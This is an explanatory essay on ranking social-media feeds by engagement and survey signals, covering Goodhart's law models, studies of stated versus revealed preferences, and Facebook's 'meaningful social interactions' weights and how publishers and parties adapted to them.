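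A platform can survey only a small fraction of views, so to rank by survey answers it has to predict the rest. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the model would put two posts in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Noise in the answers partly explains the low correlation, and the crowding of answers at 4 and 5 may also contribute, because it leaves little variation to predict. A small advantage can still be useful to a feed that makes billions of such choices. But several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users than others, and that its performance differed between subjects such as cats and politics, so an average correlation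 can hide users or subjects for which the model hardly works.

### Forecasting one's own ratings

Most surveys ask about something the person has already seen. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens also asked members to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen. In a row on its homepage, it showed members a film and asked whether they had seen it. Those who hadn't could say how they expected to rate it and how sure they were. Chen and colleagues used the answers to test whether people know something about their own taste that a recommender cannot learn from past ratings.

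The site showed about 3.0 million prompts to 22,382 members, and 98.8% of the prompts went unanswered. Still, about one member in seven gave at least one forecast, for a total of 26,020. The researchers could check a forecast only if the member later rated the film, and they ignored ratings entered within a day. Most of those came within half an hour, too soon for the member to have watched the film, so the members were probably correcting a mistake. This left 551 forecasts by 277 members.

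The researchers compared these forecasts with MovieLens's own predictions and with three models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. One model estimated a taste profile for each member, another used the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combined all the automated predictions with facts about the film and the member.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
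|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar-films model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Taste-profile model | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members' own forecasts were the most accurate, and adding them to everything the combined model used cut its squared error by 26%. Members' confidence in their forecasts added little. MovieLens did badly partly because most of the 551 films came from the hundred it had ranked highest for that member, so its predictions were all similar. But recommenders mostly have to choose among such films.

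The trained models matched the members on some measures. They were worse at ordering a member's films, but the difference could be due to chance because only 77 members had rated two or more films differently. When at least ninety days separated the forecast from the rating, the taste-profile model ordered 66% of pairs correctly and the similar-films model 73%, compared with 56% for the members, though this comparison included only 27 people. The models also did at least as well as the members on 238 films that the members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier, usually years earlier. The correlation was 0.67 for the members and between 0.70 and 0.73 for the taste-profile and similar-films models. These were mostly old, popular films, and the members had rated many others, so the models had plenty of data.

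Forecasts matched ratings well even for those forgotten films, which members had rated before forecasting. This helps to answer the objection that a member who has predicted four stars might later give four stars to be consistent, much as a displayed score can pull a rating towards it. In the main sample, the correlation remained at 0.69 when the researchers counted only ratings entered at least thirty days after the forecast.

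Selection is harder to rule out. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones. After this correction, the correlation for films with a realistic chance of being rated was 0.75 for the members and 0.53 for the taste-profile model. The correction assumes that, once the recorded differences are accounted for, a member's opinion of a film doesn't affect whether she rates it. That assumption may well be wrong, because the LaunchCast listeners said their opinions did affect whether they rated. MovieLens members are also film enthusiasts, and the 277 had chosen both to answer the prompt and to rate the film.

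The forecasts have limited practical value because members' earlier forecasts about other films, even similar ones, did not detectably improve the predictions. A platform would have to ask about each film it was considering, and almost all of those questions would go unanswered. The study also compared one self-report with another. It found that people can predict how many stars they will give a film, but it does not show how well those stars reflect whether the film was worth their time.

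### Disagreements between answers and behaviour

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react naturally. Half the posts came from reliable or educational sources, and the rest from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan ones. The participants then saw eight new posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable or educational sources, but they had not engaged significantly more with such posts in the mock feed.

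Twenty people who showed such a gap were then interviewed, and each built a news feed for an invented person from fifteen posts. On average, their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. The exceptions included two participants who deliberately thought like a social media company and chose posts that would keep people on the site. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable and ended up with attention-grabbing posts, so their stated preferences were inaccurate despite their good intentions.

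The researchers screened out four people who showed no gap, so the study can't establish how common such gaps are. Participants also reacted to the feed against a visible timer, with instructions to follow their instincts, while in the coin task they had to weigh the posts against one another. Some of the gap may therefore come from deciding quickly in one task and carefully in the other, rather than from the method of answering.

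Kim and colleagues regard the careful decision as closer to what people really want, drawing on the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of deciding and a slower, reflective one. Emotional and divisive posts appeal to the fast one, and habit and limited self-control keep people engaged. On this view, a student who opens an app for five minutes and stays for an hour has not shown that she wanted to stay that long. A system that learns from her behaviour will treat the extra time as a preference and offer her more of the same. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many more appearing.

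The opposing view is that the survey answers are misleading, because people tell researchers what they think they ought to want. Netflix's experience with documentaries fits this view, and so does a subscriber who pays for a serious newspaper but reads only the sport. If she is content with that, a system that filled her feed with foreign policy would be serving her self-image rather than giving her what she wants to read.

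Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by not labelling any posts as divisive and by having participants build a feed for someone else. The second precaution may have made the problem worse. People choosing news for a stranger are likely to think about what a person ought to read, and the researchers say they wanted to draw out such judgements. The coins are better evidence on this point, since participants spent them on their own ideal feed. The researchers concede that people's true preferences may be impossible to establish.

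The two measures may record different preferences, although both views assume that one of them is wrong. The coins concern the general mix of a feed, while a click concerns one post at one moment. Someone can sincerely want more science in her feed and still prefer a joke at the end of a long day.

Behaviour also depends on how a company presents the choice, just as survey answers depend on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a court case, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. A researcher could defend either figure as the revealed preference for hiding like counts, although the second is nearly fifty times the first.

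## Why the gap can grow when the signal is optimised

Clicks and ratings contain errors even when nobody acts on them. A company that ranks by them searches a large stock of items for those with the highest scores. Some of these items are good, and others rank highly because their scores overstate their quality. A more intensive search can find more of both kinds.

This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, which came up earlier with misleading headlines. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

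| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores come from real value plus lucky errors | The article with the highest predicted click rate is good, but less good than its score suggests |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Someone who watches for twenty minutes is probably happier than someone who leaves after one, but someone who watches for six hours may be unable to stop |
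| Causal | A company raises the signal without changing whatever used to produce it | Satisfied users leave more comments, so a company adds pop-ups that ask for comments, and gets more comments from people who are no more satisfied |
| Adversarial | Other people adapt to the signal for their own ends | Publishers learn that comments count and write posts that start arguments |

The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's own researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions.

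Each form calls for a different response. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post, Garrabrant writes that the highest-scoring option is still the best choice if the regressional form is the only problem. He suggests choosing an option with a high but not extreme score to guard against the extremal form. A company can guard against the causal form by checking that whatever raises the signal also raises satisfaction. For the adversarial form, Garrabrant suggests little beyond keeping the measure secret, which X stopped doing when it published its weights.

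A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional form doesn't resemble what Goodhart described. The mathematics supports the objection, because the statistical relationship between the signal and the goal doesn't collapse in that form.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Let V be an item's true value to the user and E the error in its score, so that the score is U = V + E. Measure all three from their averages, so that zero means average. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected value of an item with score U is then

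expected V = U × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD). With bell curves, the best prediction of V from U is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. The error has no connection with the value, so the covariance is simply var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(E). If value and error vary equally, the slope is a half, and on average half of any high score is real.

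The formula is easier to use in standard deviations (SD). If r is the correlation between score and value, an item whose score is 3 SD above average has an expected value r × 3 SD above average. The highest of 1,000 scores lies about 3.24 SD above average. The table gives the expected value of the highest-scoring item for the correlations mentioned earlier for MovieLens members' forecasts (about 0.7) and one platform's predictions of survey answers (about 0.2).

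| Number of candidates | Score of the winner | Expected value if r = 0.7 | Expected value if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 1.1 SD | 0.31 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 2.3 SD | 0.65 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 SD | 3.4 SD | 0.97 SD |

The gap between score and value grows as the search widens. At a correlation of 0.7, it is about 0.5 SD for the best of ten and about 1.5 SD for the best of a million. This shortfall does not mean the wider search harms the user, who is better served by the best of a million than by the best of ten even when the correlation is only 0.2. A company makes a mistake here only if it treats the winning score as an estimate of how satisfied the user will be.

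Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign". Among items with ever higher scores, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero, yet the expected value keeps rising. They also extend the formula to errors that depend on value:

expected V = U × (var(V) + cov) ÷ (var(V) + var(E) + 2cov)

Here cov is the covariance of value and error. It is negative if the signal tends to overrate poor items, as clicks do when thin articles have the most exciting headlines. If var(V) is 1, var(E) is 4 and cov is −1.5, the slope is −0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25, so items with higher scores tend to be worse.

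A proxy like that would do damage from the start, and anyone who checked a random sample of items would see the negative correlation. If value and error jointly follow bell curves, the slope of expected value against the proxy score is constant, so a proxy that helps a little under light optimisation cannot become harmful under heavier optimisation. Something else must explain why a signal might work well for years and then backfire.

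### When extreme errors are common

The gap may grow because of how the signal's errors are distributed. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that fewer than 1% of the items more than 4 standard deviations above average are more than 5 above it. An item can therefore reach a very high score most easily by combining high value with a large error in its favour.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a light-tailed one. Reshare counts may be heavy-tailed, since everyone who shares a post shows it to more people who can share it again. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and the items' true values aren't, an item with an enormous score is probably an ordinary item with an enormous error. As the company raises the score it requires, the expected value of the chosen items first rises, then falls back to the average for all items.

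*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a version of this result for AI models trained on human feedback. The reward models it measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the danger there was hypothetical. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix to the blog posts behind the paper, gives the condition for independent errors. Roughly, the errors must be heavy-tailed, and the ratio of their tail to the tail of the values must grow faster than linearly with the size of the extreme.

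A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of those posts, objected to the word "catastrophic" because the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. For a feed, that would mean items no better or worse than a random draw from the candidates, so ranking would waste the company's effort but leave users no worse off.

The outcome reverses if values have a heavier tail than the errors in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between score and value among the top items then approaches 1. So the tails matter more than the overall correlation. A very high score is good evidence of an exceptional item if exceptional items are more common than very large scoring errors.

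They also estimate how strictly a company can select before heavy-tailed errors cause trouble, when values lie between fixed limits. With a correlation of 0.9, trouble can start once the company keeps less than about half of the items. With a correlation of 0.99, it can start at 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. X's feed shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, or around 1%, and no signal described so far is nearly that accurate.

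That estimate shouldn't be applied directly to a real feed, because it is sensitive to the assumed distribution of values. In another of the paper's examples, values also had heavy tails, though lighter than those of the errors, and trouble began only when selection reached about one item in four million.

Click-through rate may also be safer in this respect than viewing time or reshares, because it cannot exceed 1, which limits how far it can overrate an item.

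Whatever the distribution of a signal's errors, the expected value of the top-scoring items can fall below average only if the errors depend on the items' true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst items have the most extreme errors, and the expected value of the top-scoring items falls without limit.

The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes a less dramatic case in which a score is noisy for ordinary items but exact for excellent and terrible ones. The highest scores all go to ordinary items, because only they can be badly overrated. Selecting on the score would work if it were equally noisy for every item, but it fails here because the score is more accurate for the best items.

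El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changes its users' tastes. Each simulated user had a fixed underlying preference, but what she wanted at any moment drifted towards what she had already been shown. The measure used to choose between versions of the recommender was calculated as if this drift were much weaker than it was. Across 100,000 versions, the measure correlated strongly with actual satisfaction (0.8), but the version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 for satisfaction. Another version scored 56,539 for satisfaction. They don't present this as evidence about real platforms, but it illustrates a weakness of testing recommenders on old records, which cannot include the ways a new recommender will change its users.

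### An item worth 99 still gets one click

These results start from an assumed pattern of errors and don't explain how a recommender would produce it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) attributes the errors to the fact that a click counts the same whether the user mildly likes an item or loves it.

On each visit in their model, a platform shows a user two items, and she picks one or leaves. Popular items are fairly good for everyone. Niche items are wonderful for a few people and slightly worse than leaving for the rest. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to the others. Leaving is worth 0, and each option's value also varies at random from visit to visit. The model then gives these averages:

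| What the platform shows | Chance that a user picks an item | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche item | 76% | 2.38 |

The mixed pair is worth 28% more on average but gets fewer clicks. It raises the chance of a click from 84% to almost 100% for a user who loves the niche item. The platform can record only this gain of 16 percentage points, even though the item is worth 99 times as much to her. Each of the other 99 users becomes about 9 points less likely to click. Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement should never show the niche item, so it never learns which users are enthusiasts.

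Their remedy is to begin with one popular and one niche item, and to switch to two popular ones when the user's choices suggest that she isn't an enthusiast. When enthusiasts are very rare, one refusal of the niche item is nearly always enough. A platform that counts only the current visit loses 10.6% of its engagement, and its users gain 29.3% in value. If it gives each future visit 99% of the weight of the one before, it loses only 0.12% of engagement while users gain 53.4%. The loss almost disappears because the experiment takes only a visit or two and the benefit continues for as long as the user keeps coming back.

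The platform still observes only clicks, so the model is an argument against choosing items solely for their immediate clicks, not against using clicks to learn about people.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the item's value to each enthusiast rises in proportion as enthusiasts become rarer. Their share of the total value then stays about the same, but the item's value to each of them reaches 999 when they are one user in a thousand. Few real items can be worth that much. When Besbes and colleagues tried other distributions of value and a platform with no advance knowledge of them, clicks and value conflicted for only some of the distributions. They also included only one niche. A real platform might have thousands, and offering each user an item from every one would take far more than a visit or two.

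### One more item

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform observes how long they stay and assumes, as revealed preference suggests, that longer sessions mean happier users.

Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side is still getting something out of the session. While that lasts, each item gives her an average value v and costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Once she has had enough, she wants to leave. But each item has a probability p of tempting her impulsive side into the next one, and then she pays W and gets nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages are

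items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value of a session = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the second result would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, more tempting content has the following effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value of a session to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
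| 0.91 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest possible session gives her no benefit. The platform can't detect this problem from session length alone, because better content can lengthen sessions too. If p is 0 and the platform raises q from 0.9 to 0.95, she looks at 20 items and gets a value of 20. A session of 19 highly moreish items is almost as long but gives her a value of only 1.

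Content that tempts people is often more enjoyable as well. Suppose the value of an item rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at a moreishness of about 0.68, where she looks at 12 items and gets a value of 14.7. Up to that point, the platform is right to pursue longer sessions. If it continues, it can more than double their length, to about 29 items, but their value to her falls to zero. Session length can therefore turn from a useful proxy into a harmful one without any unusual errors, simply because something different is making the sessions longer.

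The model assumes that the reflective side's judgement is the user's real interest, a question the survey evidence did not settle. It also assumes that she can predict how a typical visit will go, so she never keeps using a service that makes her worse off. Real people may misjudge how their visits will go, in which case the damage could be greater than in the model.

Companies also observe more than session length. Users differ in how much temptation they will put up with, so on a real platform some would quit long before others, and falling retention could warn the company. In an experiment by Zou and colleagues, people mostly spent less time on a video service but came back slightly more often. The model would predict that result if the new ranking removed videos that people used to open on impulse.

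### What the objective leaves out

A company can also measure something valuable quite accurately and still do harm by leaving out something else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100.

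Revenue and engagement are the easiest of the four to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise those two. The starting values below are invented, to represent a chronological feed with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
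| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because the feed has too little of what the proxy measures. Past the middle row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain in revenue or engagement. The proxy rises throughout, and the measurements remain accurate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under certain conditions, any fixed objective that omits something people value will eventually leave them worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. The main condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The omitted qualities must also be able to fall a long way, whereas in the table the loss stops when they reach zero.

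A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising because the model assumes that any improvement uses up some of a limited budget. If every gain requires a loss elsewhere, any quality the signal omits will suffer. In practice, a company can sometimes improve several things at once, for example by replacing a dull, inaccurate post with a lively, accurate one. The assumption becomes more realistic once the easy improvements have run out, so the model probably describes a mature recommender better than a new one.

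In the model, users do gain if the system can hold the omitted qualities steady while it improves the others. They also gain if the designer keeps revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, provided that the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than the designer can react. Companies already revise their ranking weights, and this result is an argument for doing it often. But the designer in the model can see the level of all four qualities, while a company that has no measure of well-being can't tell when to give it more weight.

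### Reach, engagement and quality at Facebook

In all three models, engagement stops being a good guide at some point, but the models don't show whether a real platform has reached it. The best-known evidence comes from Facebook, whose researchers asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and compared the answers with how many people each post had reached. According to a 2020 internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average.

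If a post's value and the error in its score were independent, the highest-scoring posts would be at least as good as the average post, even with heavy-tailed errors. Facebook's top posts were worse than average. So if reach is a reasonable proxy for the ranking score, the features that made posts spread must have been related to those that made people disapprove of them.

Reach depends not only on ranking but also on how many followers an author has and who shares the post. Posts with a small audience probably include a lot of family photographs, which hardly anyone would call bad for the world, while posts that reach millions are more likely to concern news and politics. The difference might therefore reflect the subjects of the posts more than any effect of ranking. The survey question also measures quality rather than satisfaction.

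Facebook then tried to act on the finding. *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often, and the team looked for a different approach. Those posts, or others that the model confused with them, had apparently been bringing people back. A company that measured satisfaction by visits would conclude that users preferred the old feed.

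The clearest statement about satisfaction comes from Facebook's chief executive. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg (2018) discussed borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules without doing so. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that people engage with such posts more on average "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a signal that works for ordinary posts fails at the edge of what a platform allows. It also fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, since people act first and disapprove later. The remark carries weight because Zuckerberg ran a company that depended on engagement. But it describes an average, and the quoted passage gives no figures for how many people disliked the posts or how strongly.

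Similar patterns have appeared on other platforms. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with more engagement tended to have lower quality scores. The relationship did not appear everywhere, but it was stronger for political and health content, and for shares, particularly when a post had passed through a long chain of them. A 2019 analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's internal scale.

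The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, examined the lists of most-viewed posts and links that Facebook published in 2021 and 2022. It found that 60% to 80% of the posts failed at least one basic check. The checks covered anonymous accounts and copied material as well as rule-breaking, so a harmless copied joke would also fail.

### Correlations among items already selected for display

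Most studies of engagement and quality can examine only the posts that a platform chose to show. That selection can create a correlation between engagement and quality that doesn't exist among all the posts the platform could have shown, or hide one that does.

Suppose a platform has 400 candidate posts, with 100 of each kind: engaging and good, engaging and poor, dull and good, dull and poor. Engagement and quality are unrelated, because half of the engaging posts and half of the dull ones are good. The ranking formula gives one point for engagement and one for quality, and the feed shows every post with at least one point. That removes the 100 dull, poor posts. Among the remaining 300, half of the engaging posts and all of the dull ones are good. A researcher who sees only the feed will find that engaging posts are more likely to be poor, but only because of how the formula selected them.

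A different rule can produce the opposite pattern. If the company instead removes posts that are engaging but poor, because they would spread furthest, every engaging post left in the feed is good, while only half of the dull ones are. Engagement then looks like a sign of quality, and the company may conclude that it no longer needs the rule, even though the rule caused the pattern.

Selection weakens correlations even when a company ranks by a single score. In the bell-curve model, a score that correlates with value at 0.7 across all items correlates at about 0.29 among the top 1% by score. Someone who studied only those top items might dismiss the score as nearly useless, even though most of its usefulness was in selecting them.

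Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. On Facebook in 2020, a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. On Twitter, users kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quality scores in both companies' ranked feeds may account for these differences, so the results aren't clear evidence that ranking by engagement improves quality.

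This bias doesn't easily explain Facebook's finding about reach. If a formula rewards both engagement and quality, and the two are unrelated, the posts with the widest reach should be better than average, but Facebook found that they were worse. Participants in the workshop knew about the selection problem and still thought the evidence was often sufficient to show a negative relationship.

A company could get a more direct answer by adding a few randomly chosen candidate posts to users' feeds and asking them about those posts, much as Yahoo did when it played random songs to LaunchCast listeners. The sample would include posts the ranking formula would have hidden, so it could show how engagement and quality are related before the formula selects posts. Some users would see posts the company expected them to dislike.

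## How publishers, users and chatbots adapt to the signal

A company can use a random sample of posts to measure how engagement relates to quality, but the relationship may not hold a year later, because writers can see which posts did well. If the company starts to reward comments, writers produce more posts like their most-discussed ones, and a comment becomes weaker evidence that a post was worth reading. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though writers don't have to know the ranking formula or intend to deceive anyone, since a publisher who repeats whatever worked last week will have the same effect.

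### Choosing headlines by their clicks

Publishers can speed up this process by testing headlines. Upworthy, an American website, wrote several for each story, showed them to readers at random and kept the one that drew the most clicks. Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed an archive of these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The archive covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which readers saw 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

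The average click-through rate was about 1.5%, so one more negative word added only about four clicks per 10,000 showings. That is still enough to decide a close test, and an editor who always picks the winner will publish gloomier headlines over time without meaning to. The headlines in a test led to the same story, so a better article can't explain the extra clicks. However, the tests came from one site with an unusual style, and the researchers counted emotional words without judging whether the headlines were accurate.

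Readers can learn to distrust exciting headlines, but Cunningham describes a model in which this doesn't solve the problem. Each headline promises the reader some value, s. An honest publisher's headline delivers it, and a dishonest publisher's headline delivers nothing. Dishonest publishers write whatever gets the most clicks, so they crowd into the most exciting headlines until readers trust those less. The crowding stops when all headlines above some threshold k are equally attractive to a reader who allows for the risk of a lie. This requires

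share of headlines that are true = k ÷ s

A headline twice as exciting as the threshold is true half the time, and one four times as exciting is true a quarter of the time. Headlines below the threshold are all true, because nobody gains by faking them. All headlines above the threshold get the same click-through rate, so a company can't use clicks to find the true ones. In the model, readers don't remember which publishers lied to them, so it fits a feed full of unfamiliar sources better than a newspaper's website.

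### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of this kind began in January 2018, when Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's News Feed, which he then ran, would favour posts that friends and family were likely to discuss and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had foreseen some of the ways people would adapt. Zuckerberg said that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

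Facebook also introduced its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to reverse a decline in likes, comments and reshares through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Staff had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also examined experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments, in order to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what encouraged authors to post, which isn't the same as what readers wanted to see. The main values for early 2018 were:

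| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. The company then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as nine likes before any multiplier. A reshare with a few words added also earned 30 points, although the survey had found that many people cared little about reshares of their posts, which they saw as between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

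The change achieved much of what the business wanted. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But Facebook found that it was losing daily users on Android phones in India, and by September it was using a mixture of MSI and recommended videos in 11 countries. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

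Users reported only small benefits. Documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, or from 1,000 people to about 1,005 in groups of the same size. A separate survey of 100,000 people compared the change with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. That result doesn't support Zuckerberg's main public argument for the change, but it doesn't refute it either, because ranking experiments rarely move such broad measures enough to detect.

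Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt their feeds had got worse. This could be consistent with the holdout result, because a holdout compares two groups at the same moment, and both see posts by the same publishers. If publishers respond to the new ranking with angrier posts, some of those posts reach the holdout group too, so both groups' feeds get worse and the comparison understates the harm. The surveys can't prove this happened, since people had other reasons to be unhappy with Facebook that year.

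### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, which mocked things that white people say, received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had a commercial reason to complain.

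Facebook's own research gave him some support. In November 2018 an employee found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The employee warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their readers. This kind of analysis can't easily separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the subject, because a story about abortion may attract both angry comments and curious readers. Nieman Lab (2021) describes an outside report from 2019 that found the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

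Political parties told Facebook that they had changed their posts deliberately. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but said "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

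These accounts come from the parties themselves, which may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own decisions to run nasty campaigns. Independent figures are also hard to interpret. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began before the new ranking started, with clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017 that would have made people angry under any ranking formula.

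Facebook denied that its ranking had caused society's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launching it. Replying for the company to the newspaper's wider series, Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, rejected the accusation that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. Stone's point is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political division in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that publishers and parties had made their posts more hostile to suit the formula.

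### Changing the weights back

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in the feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In tests, weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change on other subjects but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In 2021 the company stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments or shares.

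The weights on emoji reactions also fell. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, give their values relative to a like:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The original reasoning was that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and so showed a stronger response. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended this reasoning and pointed out that people used "love" far more often than "angry". In 2020 people clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons.

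Publishers care about the points their next post can earn, and anger was concentrated in a small part of the feed. Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't change. The company adjusted other signals in the same period, so this change may not account for the whole improvement. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes and which people had used to push posts up the feed.

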